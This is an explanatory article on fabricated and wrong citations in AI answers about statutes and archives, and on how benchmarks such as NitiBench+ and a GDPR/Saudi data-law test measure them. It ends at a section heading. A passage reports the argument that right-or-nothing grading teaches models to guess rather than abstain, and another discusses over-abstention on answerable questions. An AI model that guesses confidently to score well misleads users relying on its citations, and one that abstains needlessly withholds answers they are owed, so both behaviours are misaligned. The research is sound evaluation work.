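# Fabricated citations in AI answers about official documents, and how they are measured

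## What a fabricated citation is and what a test can check

A fabricated citation is a reference that matches no real source, such as a ruling that no court handed down, a section that a statute does not have, or a catalogue number assigned to no box. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, mix these references in with genuine ones, usually in the correct format. Archivists often see them because people write in to ask for the documents. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose research archives are heavily used, published an *Important notice* about the problem in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). It warned that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano reported in Scientific American, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that people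 have gone looking for a *Journal of International Relief* that never existed.

Vergano also spoke to the Library of Virginia, whose staff estimate that ChatGPT now writes 15% of the reference questions they receive by email. Only some of those emails contain a fabricated citation. In *AI for Archival Research?*, staff at the Hagley library in Delaware ask researchers to check anything an AI search finds against the library's own databases. In June 2026, thirty archivists, scholars and technologists met in Michigan to discuss how AI is affecting this kind of work. Courtney, Farrell and Johnston (2026) published the meeting's recommendations in November in *Archivists in the Loop*. Invented rulings have also appeared in official decisions about individual people.

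### Proving that something does not exist

Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published book can be traced through library catalogues, shops and other people's footnotes. A letter in an archive sits in one folder and has one catalogue entry, or none if an archivist hasn't written it yet. So a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a citation was fabricated. The ICRC points out that the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made the reference up.

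An existence check looks up a citation in a register, statute book or database to see whether the source is real. These checks can go badly wrong, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes how İlter's own audit did. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked about the numbers, İlter rechecked the data and the rate fell to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012 checkable ones.

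The original software had extracted the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the words after them. Lookups of these identifiers failed, and the software recorded each failure as a "phantom". None of its 939 phantoms corresponded to a fabricated reference. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers from which the software had extracted no citations.

Nine of the 13 were also what İlter calls chimeric, meaning they combined parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so checking the identifier alone would not have caught them. İlter recommends that auditors record "not found" and "not checked" as separate outcomes and never treat a failed lookup as proof that a citation was fabricated.

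### How a model writes a reference without looking anything up

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it until it predicts well which words come next. The finished model retains the patterns in that text, but only occasionally an exact copy of a passage. References follow such patterns. For example, the reference for a will in the UK National Archives' series PROB 11 consists of the series, a volume number and an item number. A model trained on many of these references can easily write another in the same format, but it can't infer which numbers belong to a particular will, because no pattern connects them.

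Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put this in mathematical form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that, after the first stage of training, a model's rate of erroneous output is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting valid statements from plausible errors, apart from small correction terms. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the model fails at this sorting unless the fact appeared often enough in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Catalogue numbers are plausibly the same kind of fact.

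In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None of them searched the web. Each gave a different title, university and year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

Lyn James, a family historian, told Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, in *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*, that she had asked Gemini for the will of Francis Beaton. It gave her four PROB 11 references in turn. All four were in the National Archives' catalogue, but they belonged to other men. PROB 11/221/421, for instance, is the will of Lazarus Swett. When she asked how it had found them, Gemini replied at length that it had guessed numbers that "looked" plausible. That explanation fits the theory, but it is generated text too, so it is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. The references were wrong citations rather than fabricated ones in the strict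 sense, because each led to a real source but not to the one that answers the question.

A model answers from memory when it has no documents or search tool. When it answers with retrieval, a search tool first supplies documents, and the model uses their text to write its answer. This removes the main reason for inventing a reference, but the model may still make mistakes when copying one. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer-science papers and asked for the full references.

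With web search alone, 28.2% of the references were perfect and 6.7% had false details, often believable ones, such as "Manal Abu Hammad" for the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad. With a tool for searching a bibliographic database, the agents gave no false details but left something out of 36.5% of the references they typed. Copying the record directly from the database into a file eliminated these omissions too, and 82.7% of the references were then perfect. Nearly all the rest were for real papers other than the ones Szeider had described.

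### What to ask of a citation

Even a source that exists may not help. A support check compares a claim with the text of the cited source, and if the source does not back the claim, the citation is unsupported. In law, somebody also has to check that the source applies to the case at hand, since a rule for England can back a sentence word for word but be irrelevant to a dispute in Scotland. Legislatures also amend their laws, so an accurate quotation from last decade's version can be useless if it differs from the text in force, which is the wording that applied on the date that matters to the question.

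Researchers divide these questions differently, and the labels can mislead. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, scores whether each source exists, how faithfully the report describes it, and its "applicability", meaning whether it supports the particular claim it accompanies. This is closer to a support check than to the question about England and Scotland.

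An existence check can be almost mechanical. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared titles letter by letter with four bibliographic indexes and reviewed the candidate matches by hand, without using a language model to classify anything. A support check requires reading the source. When there are thousands of citations, an LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's answers or citations, often does this. It is fast, but its verdicts need checking against human ones. In *NitiBench+*, a test on Thai law, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) use an LLM judge to grade legal reasoning but acknowledge that it cannot fully replace an expert, especially where a point of law is finely balanced. They check whether cited sections exist by looking them up.

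### One answer with five citations

In an invented example, a woman asks a Scottish council in May 2024 for a planning file from 1999. She then asks a chatbot how long the council has to reply, and whether the file counts as a historical record under freedom-of-information law. The chatbot answers that the council has 20 working days, and that the file is not yet historical because 30 years have not passed. It gives four citations for the deadline and one for the claim about the file.

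Section 10 of the *Freedom of Information (Scotland) Act 2002* is the right source for the deadline. A Scottish public authority must comply promptly, and by the twentieth working day at the latest. The official legislation website lists the section as up to date to 14 June 2024, which covers the request.

The chatbot also cites section 10 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. That section also sets a deadline of 20 working days, in nearly the same words, but a Scottish council answers requests under the Scottish Act.

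Its next citation is section 20 of the *Freedom of Information (Scotland) Act 2002*, which gives the person asking for information 40 working days to demand a review. The section does not support the claim about 20 days.

The chatbot's answer about the file relies on an outdated version of the Scottish Act's rule on historical records. A 2013 order cut the time after which a record becomes historical from 30 years to 15, with some exceptions, as National Records of Scotland explains on its page *The Freedom of Information (Scotland) Act 2002*. A file from 1999 had very probably become a historical record already.

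The remaining citation for the deadline is to a "Council Replies (Scotland) Order 2019", which does not exist. The name is made up for this example.

| Citation | Exists | Supports the claim | Applies to the case | Wording in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Act, section 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK Act, section 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scottish Act, section 20 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
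| Scottish Act, 30-year rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Council Replies Order" | No | – | – | – |

If only a reference that matches no real source counts as fabricated, the chatbot fabricated one citation in five, or 20%. A tester who also counts the unsupported citation gets 40%, and one who counts every citation that fails any check gets 80%. Under the strictest definition, the rate per answer is 100%, since there is only one answer. If that answer were in a batch of ten, each with five citations and the other nine flawless, the strict rate would be 2% of citations or 10% of answers. All of these figures are correct, so a rate means little until the tester has said what counts as fabricated and what the denominator is.

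For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics in April 2023, then searched for all 636 works the models cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Walters and Wilder counted a real article cited with the wrong journal title as an error, not a fabrication, and they found substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's real citations and 24% of GPT-4's. Counting both errors and fabrications raises the rates to roughly 74% and 38%.

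Those numbers are now out of date, and later results vary widely by model. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested models from memory on Thai statutes in late 2026, the strongest invented almost no sections, while a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) invented more than half of those it cited.

### When no answer is the right answer

A model can also lower its fabrication rate by answering less often. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models to supply from memory a missing reference in biomedical passages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, with fabrications in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. When it did answer, it fabricated the reference 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses and hardly ever declined, so its rate is higher than Opus 4.8's across all responses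 but lower when refusals are excluded.

An abstention is a reply such as "I know of no source for this" in place of an answer. It is the correct reply to an unanswerable question, meaning one that the law, the documents or the record do not answer. Somebody who asks for the will of a man who left none should be told that there isn't one. Most of the models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely abstained, with 24 of the 26 declining less than 3% of the time. The ICRC's notice that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists was therefore a fair description of their usual behaviour, but it is too strong as a general statement, as the Opus 4.8 figures show.

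Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication partly to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so developers who tune their models for such tests are tuning them to guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and abstaining would score higher.

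The opposite fault is over-abstention, or abstaining on a question that has an answer. A model that always abstained would never fabricate a citation but would be useless, so a test needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. Even a modest push towards caution can cause over-abstention. In a 50-question test of older OpenAI models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain reduced GPT-4o's unfounded answers to zero but led to 10% over-abstention.

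## Do the cited laws exist? The Thai benchmark NitiBench+

Statutes are easier to check than letters in an archive, because a country passes a finite number of them, numbers their sections and publishes the text. If a collection of statutes is complete enough, failing to find a cited law in it is good evidence that the citation is fabricated. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used such a collection for Thailand, with 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections in 5,912 laws. It includes both the old versions of each section and the wording current on 1 September 2026. From this and a large set of court decisions, they built NitiBench+, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions. Their leaderboard of 33 language models dates from 13 November 2026.

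### From court decisions to test questions

Every item in the benchmark comes from a real case. One case, which the Thai Supreme Court decided in 2014, concerned a woman with voluntary social insurance who had died with no spouse, children, living parents or named beneficiary. Her sister claimed the woman's old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. A lower court had held that the money belonged to the estate and passed to the statutory heirs.

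The model receives the facts, the date and a set of questions, such as whether the lower court was right. It has to give a verdict, its reasoning and the sections of law it relies on. The Supreme Court's answer was no. Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act listed the relatives who could receive the lump sum, and siblings were not among them. ("Quater" is a label for a section that a legislature has inserted between two existing numbers.)

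The benchmark has 1,670 items like this, with 4,071 questions in total, drawn from decisions dated 1949 to 2026. The items come from the Supreme Court (1,303), the Supreme Administrative Court (317) and the Constitutional Court (50), and cover 17 areas of law, from family disputes to government contracts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked out difficult cases in which the court had applied at least three provisions. Claude Fable 5 then turned each decision into facts, questions and a reference answer copied word for word from the ruling. Software checked the copied passages, and human annotators compared every item with the original decision. Other Claude models later took the test, and questions prepared by a related model could conceivably have suited them, though that could hardly affect whether the sections they cited exist.

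For the leaderboard, Akarajaradwong and colleagues set aside 500 items, 29 or 30 from each area of law, and keep them secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Of the 33 models, 13 are proprietary, meaning that users can reach them only through a provider's service, and 20 are open-weight. Each model answered the items in three settings:

- From memory, it had only the facts, the questions and the date of the decision.
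- With retrieval, it could also search the statute book as often as it liked. Each search returned ten sections, and the software limited the results to text in force on the date of the decision.
- With the court's sections supplied, the prompt contained the provisions on which the court had relied, so the model only had to apply them.

### Which citations count

In the existence check, a citation counts as fabricated if the statute book contains no such law, or if the law has no section with that number. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test that classifies the errors of legal AI agents, gives an example of a missing section, "Article 1300" of the Chinese Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles.

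Akarajaradwong and colleagues leave out citations with no section number, because nobody can look them up. They also leave out citations that they can't check against the statute book: those to acts that amend other acts, to ministerial regulations, to royal decrees missing from the collection, and to sections of repealed laws whose text is missing. The fabrication rate is the number of fabricated citations divided by the number of citations they could check.

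Suppose a model cites 20 provisions. Two have no section number and three are from ministerial regulations, which leaves 15 to check. If one of the 15 cites a law that doesn't exist and two cite nonexistent sections of real laws, the fabrication rate is 3 in 15, or 20%. Wrongly counting the three regulations as fabricated because the lookup found nothing would raise the rate to 6 in 18, or 33%.

Leaving out the doubtful citations favours the models. It prevents real regulations from being counted as fabricated, but it presumably excludes invented ones too, so the published fabrication rates may be slightly too low. The check also covers only statutes, so a model could invent a Supreme Court ruling without raising its rate. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because the team has not released the statute book.

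Counting every failed lookup as a fabrication can distort the results far more. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and checked the articles they cited against an index of articles cited in Ukrainian court decisions. When the index covered about 33,000 decisions, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be fabricated, depending on the model. Ten weeks later, when it covered 58 million decisions, the rates for the same answers were 0.1% to 1.1%.

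All 54 citations that the small index had flagged were to real articles. The ranking of the models also changed, and with either index the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Four citations were missing even from the large index. Two had article numbers higher than any in their code, and one was a real article that no court in the index had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may be a repealed provision. The Thai statute book is less prone to these problems because it contains the laws themselves, whether or not a court has cited them, and keeps much of the repealed text.

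### From none to more than half

From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, about 12 per item, and all of them exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. At the other end, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model from Nvidia, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. The table gives the rates for these and some other models, and the average number of searches each ran per item when it had the search tool.

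| Model | Fabricated, from memory | Fabricated, with retrieval | Searches per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.0% | 8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.02% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.03% | 0.0% | 7.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% | 10.3 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 24.4% | 0.1% | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 37.6% | 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
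| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 6.7% | 2.9 |

The order of the top three models means little. If each citation were independent of the others, a model that fabricated one citation in 2,000 would have about a 5% chance of producing 6,157 citations with no fabrications. The proprietary models also answered each item only once, whereas 15 of the open-weight models answered three times. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for chance to explain, but all of these rates are for Thai law. They may differ for countries whose statutes are more or less common in the models' training text.

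Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted 19,815 fabricated citations across the 33 models when they answered from memory. Of these, 16,209 name a law that does not exist, and 3,606 name a real law but a section it does not have. Most of the nonexistent laws came from Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which were among the models that answered three times, so the totals are a poor guide to what other models get wrong. Readers will probably find a made-up section harder to spot than a made-up law, because searching for the law's title brings up a real law.

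Extra training on legal text did not eliminate fabricated citations. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, Z.ai's legal version of its GLM 5.3 Flash, fabricated 11.1% of its citations when answering from memory, compared with 14.9% for the original.

A search tool reduced fabrication much more. With it, the fabrication rates of all 13 proprietary models and six open-weight models round to 0.0%, and 26 of the 33 models have rates of 1.1% or less. Most of the other seven made little or no use of the tool. Qwen3-8B, THaLLE, OpenThaiGPT and OpenThai 2.0 Legal never ran a search, and they fabricated between 11.3% and 23.8% of their citations. Typhoon-S searched on about a third of the items and fabricated 6.8% of its citations.

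Fabrication rates depend on more than whether the model searches, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that this alone decides them. In their own figures, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni both averaged 2.9 searches per item, but Omni's fabrication rate was about 13 times as high. Still, a model that has a search tool may not use it, and further training can even make it stop searching. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a version of Omni that a Thai company trained on legal text, stopped searching altogether, and its rate with retrieval is 19.4%, nearly three times Omni's.

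### Did the court cite the same sections?

A model can have a fabrication rate of zero and still answer badly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues grade answers from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's exam scale, which gives an answer with the wrong verdict at most 4 points. With retrieval, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78, the best result on the leaderboard, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.62, although both have a fabrication rate of 0.0%.

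Three LLM judges do the grading, and the final score is the median of their scores. The team had compared LLM judges with human bar examiners in earlier work, but the scores are still less certain than the results of a lookup.

Some citations are wrong even though the cited law exists. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models that answered from memory. An LLM judge rated only about half of the provisions they cited as correct, and the rest as either wrong or nonexistent.

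In the Thai benchmark, software compares the sections in a model's answer with those on which the court relied. Precision is the share of the model's citations that the court also relied on, and recall is the share of the court's sections that the model cites. A model that cited the entire statute book would have perfect recall and almost no precision. F1 combines the two in a way that keeps it low unless both are high:

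F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the case of the sister and the lump sum, the Supreme Court relied on sections 24, 77 and 77 quater of the Social Security Act and mentioned section 77 bis as background. Suppose a model cites sections 24, 77 bis and 77 quater, plus three sections of the Civil and Commercial Code on inheritance. The software ignores 77 bis because it was only background. Of the five citations left, two match the court's, so precision is 2/5, or 0.4. The model found two of the court's three sections, so recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.67 / (0.4 + 0.67), or about 0.5.

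The software compares section numbers and ignores paragraphs, so a model that cites the wrong paragraph of section 24 still gets full credit. *LexAgentHallu* treats citing the wrong paragraph as a separate type of error.

With retrieval, the 13 proprietary models have a recall of 0.69 to 0.88 but a precision of only 0.36 to 0.61. (Akarajaradwong and colleagues give 0.39 as the lowest precision in their discussion, but their full table lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 0.361.) These models find most of the court's sections but also cite many others. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest recall, at 0.880, with a precision of 0.394. Its F1 is 0.515, slightly lower than those two figures would give, because the team calculates F1 for each question and then averages the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol has the best F1, at 0.657. Some open-weight models have higher precision than recall. Gemma 4 31B, for example, cites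 fewer sections and misses more than half of the court's, with a precision of 0.642 and a recall of 0.460.

An answer can have low precision without citing irrelevant law, because judges cite what they need to decide a case and another lawyer could reasonably cite more. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked at answers that cited every section the court cited, plus an even larger number of others. Of the extra sections, 78% came from an act that the court had also cited, and these answers scored 0.45 points above the average for the same model. Precision and recall here measure agreement with a court, so they cannot replace a check of whether the citations support the answer. The benchmark also cannot show whether a model would abstain on an unanswerable question, because a court had found an answer in every case.

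### The right section in the wrong version

According to the benchmark's data, the version of section 77 quater that applied in 2014 was valid from October 2002 to October 2015. (A figure in the paper dates that wording to 1999, which makes no difference to the case.) The current version adds a paragraph under which full siblings come first if the deceased leaves none of the relatives on the original list. A model that uses the current text will therefore answer that the sister can have the money, which is wrong for a case decided in 2014.

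To catch this mistake, someone has to compare the answer with the text in force at the time. An existence check would miss it because section 77 quater is real. Precision and recall would miss it too, because the software counts a match whenever the section is the same, even if the version differs.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models on all 1,670 items, three times each. They gave the models the correct sections, either in the wording in force on the date of the decision or in today's wording. On the 759 items whose sections had since been amended, today's wording lowered the average score by 0.25 points out of 10. On the 424 items that depended on repealed sections, for which today's law has no text, the average fell by 0.79 points. On the remaining 487 items, the two texts were identical and the scores differed by only 0.01 points. Any steady bias in the LLM judges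 should affect both conditions equally, so these differences are more reliable than the scores themselves.

The loss on amended law came entirely from amendments that changed the rule. One changed a single cross-reference in section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act, which protects third parties who bought a bankrupt person's property in good faith, so the protection no longer covered the ground on which the court had revoked a sale. On the 428 items with such a change, today's wording lowered the score by 0.45 points. The other 331 amendments affected only the phrasing and did not lower the score. For example, the rule on dividing property after a divorce now refers to "each" spouse instead of "the man and the woman", but the shares are still equal.

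The current text of a law seldom reversed a verdict as it does in the sister's case. On amended law, the models agreed with the court in 57.6% of answers when they read the current text and 59.2% when they read the text in force at the time. On repealed law, they agreed in 53.9% and 58.4%. The current text mainly made the reasoning worse and barely changed the citations. Even where the rule had changed, citation F1 was only 0.04 lower.

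The strongest of the 13 models tended to lose the most points. Muse Glimmer 30B, for instance, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues expect the loss to grow as models improve, because a better model bases its answer more closely on the text it is given. That is plausible, but they tested none of the leading proprietary models in this experiment.

Old cases often involve law that has since changed. The team checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the law as it stood on 1 September 2026, and 50.7% cite at least one section that Parliament or another authority has since amended or repealed. The share ranges from 23.3% at the Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases to 67.1% at the Supreme Court. A decision counts even if only the phrasing of one cited section has changed, so today's text would mislead a reader in fewer cases than these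 figures suggest. Other countries may amend their laws at a different pace.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades models on which version of a law they use. Their earlier benchmark, NitiBench, relied on the statutes as they stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were out of date.

The NitiBench+ paper recommends that developers keep repealed law in the search index and have the software filter it by date, so that the model doesn't have to choose a version. When the 13 models searched the law in force on the date of the decision instead of today's law, their scores rose by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The scores rose more when the models were given the right text directly, partly because the search often missed it. The search found the sections the court used 40% of the time in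 today's law and 48% of the time in the law in force on the decision date. Models that rarely or never searched gained nothing.

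## Questions with no correct citation: a test on the GDPR and Saudi data-protection law

Every question in the Thai benchmark has an answer, but people sometimes ask chatbots for a legal rule that doesn't exist. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tests how three language models handle such questions.

The test covers two laws on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has 99 articles and is very widely written about online. The Saudi Personal Data Protection Law has 43 articles and dates from 2021. Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law, 120 in all, with each question in both Arabic and English.

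| Type | Questions per law | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval | 24 | Which article of the GDPR governs erasure of data? | Article 17 |
| True premise | 9 | Does Article 29 of the Saudi law govern transfers abroad? | Yes |
| False premise | 9 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification? | No |
| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline? | None |

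The true-premise example is based on one of Alrajeh's direct questions, and the others are shortened from the paper. In the false-premise example, Article 20 of the GDPR is real, but it covers people's right to take their data to another provider, not breaches. Article 20 of the Saudi law does cover breaches, so the same question about that law would have a true premise.

Questions with false premises show whether a model will correct a user's mistake or go along with it. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test on Islamic law, also uses them and credits the idea to an earlier legal test that put about 200,000 queries to four models.

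### A deadline in a different document

The 72-hour trap depends on how Saudi Arabia divides its rules between two texts. Article 20 of the *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), in the English version on a government website, requires organisations to report a data breach to the regulator but sets no deadline. The 72-hour deadline is in Article 24 of a separate document, *The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023). Article 24 of the law itself is about credit data. The EU's 72-hour deadline is in the GDPR itself, in Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*.

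Another trap question is about Article 32 of the Saudi law, which was deleted by a 2023 amendment and now consists of the single word "Repealed". According to Stokes and O'Connell (2023), in *Why the amendments proposed to the PDPL are good news for business*, it originally required the regulator to set up an electronic portal where organisations had to register and pay a fee. Alrajeh counts any subject that a model gives for Article 32 as fabricated, although a model that described the portal would be giving outdated law rather than inventing it.

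The Implementing Regulation has its own Article 32, on data protection officers, which is in force. People also confuse the Regulation with the Law. The English edition of a guide to the Regulation by the consultancy PwC, *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Personal Data Protection Law Series*, labels the rule on data protection officers "Art. 32". The Arabic edition, *سلسلة نظام حمایة البیانات الشخصیة في المملكة العربیة السعودیة*, labels it "Article 32 of the Law", which has been repealed. A model that learned from pages like this could repeat the mistake.

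Other trap questions are about a five-year limit on keeping data, fixed compensation of 500 euros, or a duty on every organisation "without exception" to appoint a data protection officer. Some are about GDPR rights, such as portability, that the Saudi law lacks according to Alrajeh.

The trap question about data portability is open to dispute. Since 2023, Article 4 of the Saudi law has let people request their data "in a readable and clear format". The law firm Simmons & Simmons lists this under "Data portability" in *10 things to note from the changes* (2023), while Stokes and O'Connell thought it unclear whether lawmakers intended such a right. A model that cites Article 4 is therefore arguably correct, but Alrajeh's answer key lists no applicable article. One researcher checked all 120 answers in the key, and a second might have caught this problem. The problem can't have changed the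 overall results much, because portability and two other GDPR rights together account for only 15 responses.

### What counts as fabrication

The models answered from memory. Alrajeh told them to rely only on the actual articles of the law and gave them the option of replying that there was no such article or that they were unsure. Nobody forced them to name a number. Software then compared each response with the key and sorted the errors:

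- a real article that is not the right one
- an article number the law doesn't have, such as Article 57 of the Saudi law
- the repealed Article 32, cited as if it had content
- a "yes" to a false premise
- an abstention on a question that has an answer.

Alrajeh's fabrication rate is the share of responses with any of the first three errors. Most of these errors are wrong citations, not fabricated ones. Suppose a model answers ten direct questions on the Saudi law with one correct article, eight real but wrong ones, and Article 57, which doesn't exist. Alrajeh's method gives a fabrication rate of 90%, while an existence check like the one on Thai law gives 10%, so the two kinds of rate can't be compared. Alrajeh publishes no separate figure for nonexistent articles, but notes that the models' citations stayed within the Saudi law's range of article numbers, so an existence check would probably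 have found few fabrications.

A model that abstains on a trap earns full marks, whether it has identified that no article applies or is merely unsure. This is generous compared with the scoring in another paper. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) marks down a model that avoids a false statement but leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. In its example, a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, although she joined the majority, and the model declines to discuss the case.

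The same applies to the Saudi deadline. "No article of the law sets one" is true, but an organisation that relied on that answer might miss the 72-hour deadline. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the duty still applies and reports 48 decisions against organisations for violating Saudi data-protection rules in the past year. A helpful answer would point to Article 24 of the Regulation. Alrajeh writes that full credit should require this, but the published scoring rules accept a plain abstention.

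### Nearly perfect on one law, mostly wrong on the other

Alrajeh ran the test on 5–7 July 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. All three were free to use, and many people and small organisations in the region get access to AI through free models. None of the three is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so the results can't be applied to them. When asked about Thai law, those stronger models almost never invented a section.

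Limits on free use also cut the test short. Alrajeh planned to collect 720 responses but got 372, only 55 of them from Gemini. The questions ran in random order, so the missing responses shouldn't favour either law or either language, but they make every figure less precise.

| Model | Responses | Direct questions correct, GDPR | Direct questions correct, Saudi law | "Fabrication", GDPR | "Fabrication", Saudi law |
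|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 164 | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

The last two columns cover all types of question. Gemini's 40% on direct questions about the Saudi law is based on roughly ten answers, so its lead over the other two models could be luck. For all three models, the gap between the two laws is too large to be luck.

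Alrajeh attributes the gap to training text, which contains far more about the GDPR. That probably explains much of the gap, but the test can't separate this effect from those of other differences between the laws. Saudi Arabia splits its rules between two documents with overlapping article numbers, and it amended the law in 2023, so older web pages describe articles that have since changed. Models can also miscite well-known legal systems. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test on US court cases, found that models answering from memory often named plausible but incorrect authorities, and that larger models and extra legal training did little to help.

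Asking in Arabic rather than English made no clear difference. GPT-OSS did better in Arabic (64% correct against 55% in English), while Nemotron and Gemini did better in English. There were too few responses to rule out a moderate effect of language, but it would be small compared with the effect of which law the question was about, so switching to English would not fix the problem.

The models correctly abstained in 50 of 56 responses to GDPR traps (89.3%) and 31 of 62 responses to Saudi ones (50.0%). In nearly all the other Saudi cases they cited an article. Alrajeh reports a fabrication rate of 66.7% for traps about deadlines that exist only in the Regulation and calls it the highest in the study, but some models had higher rates on direct questions about the Saudi law, where rates ran from 60% to 77%. The 66.7% comes from nine responses, six of which cited an article, so the true rate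 could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 88%. The repealed Article 32 came up in four responses, and two of them attributed content to it, which is too little data to estimate how often this error happens.

The models wrongly said yes to false premises in 19.2% of 52 responses, and they confirmed only 57.7% of the true premises. If true and false premises are equally common, as they were in the test, a "yes" from these models is right about three times in four. Alrajeh doesn't split these figures by law, but a "yes" is presumably less reliable for the Saudi law.

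### Wrong numbers that look right

When the models named the wrong article for an answerable question about the Saudi law, they were within three articles of the right one 40% of the time. A wrong article picked at random would be that close about 14% of the time. The most common error was being off by one article.

This is probably because lawmakers put related rules next to each other. In the Saudi law, Article 12 requires an organisation to have a privacy policy, and Article 13 lists what it must tell people when it collects their data. A model that has learned roughly where the law covers a subject, but not the exact article number, will cite a nearby article.

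The models also wrongly cited Article 13 twelve times and Article 7, on consent, ten times in answers to unrelated questions. The GDPR articles with the same numbers cover similar subjects. Article 7 sets conditions for consent, and Article 13 lists what organizations must tell people. Frequent mentions of these GDPR articles may have made the models more likely to cite the same numbers for any data-protection law.

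Alrajeh checked whether models carry GDPR article numbers over to the Saudi law, but only in the 15 responses about portability, objection and automated decisions. None of them gave the GDPR number. With so few responses, the true rate of carry-over could still be as high as about 18%, and the check would not have detected a general tendency to cite Articles 7 and 13.

A reader without legal training will rarely notice these errors. "Article 250" of a law with 43 articles is easy to catch, but a reader who looks up "Article 13" will find a real rule about personal data. Fluent writing makes the errors even harder to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took a Polish legal exam that included writing a judgment. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, while the examiners found the style and language exceptionally good. The researchers warn that such texts can mislead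 non-experts into thinking the law in them is correct.

### Does a confident answer deserve more trust?

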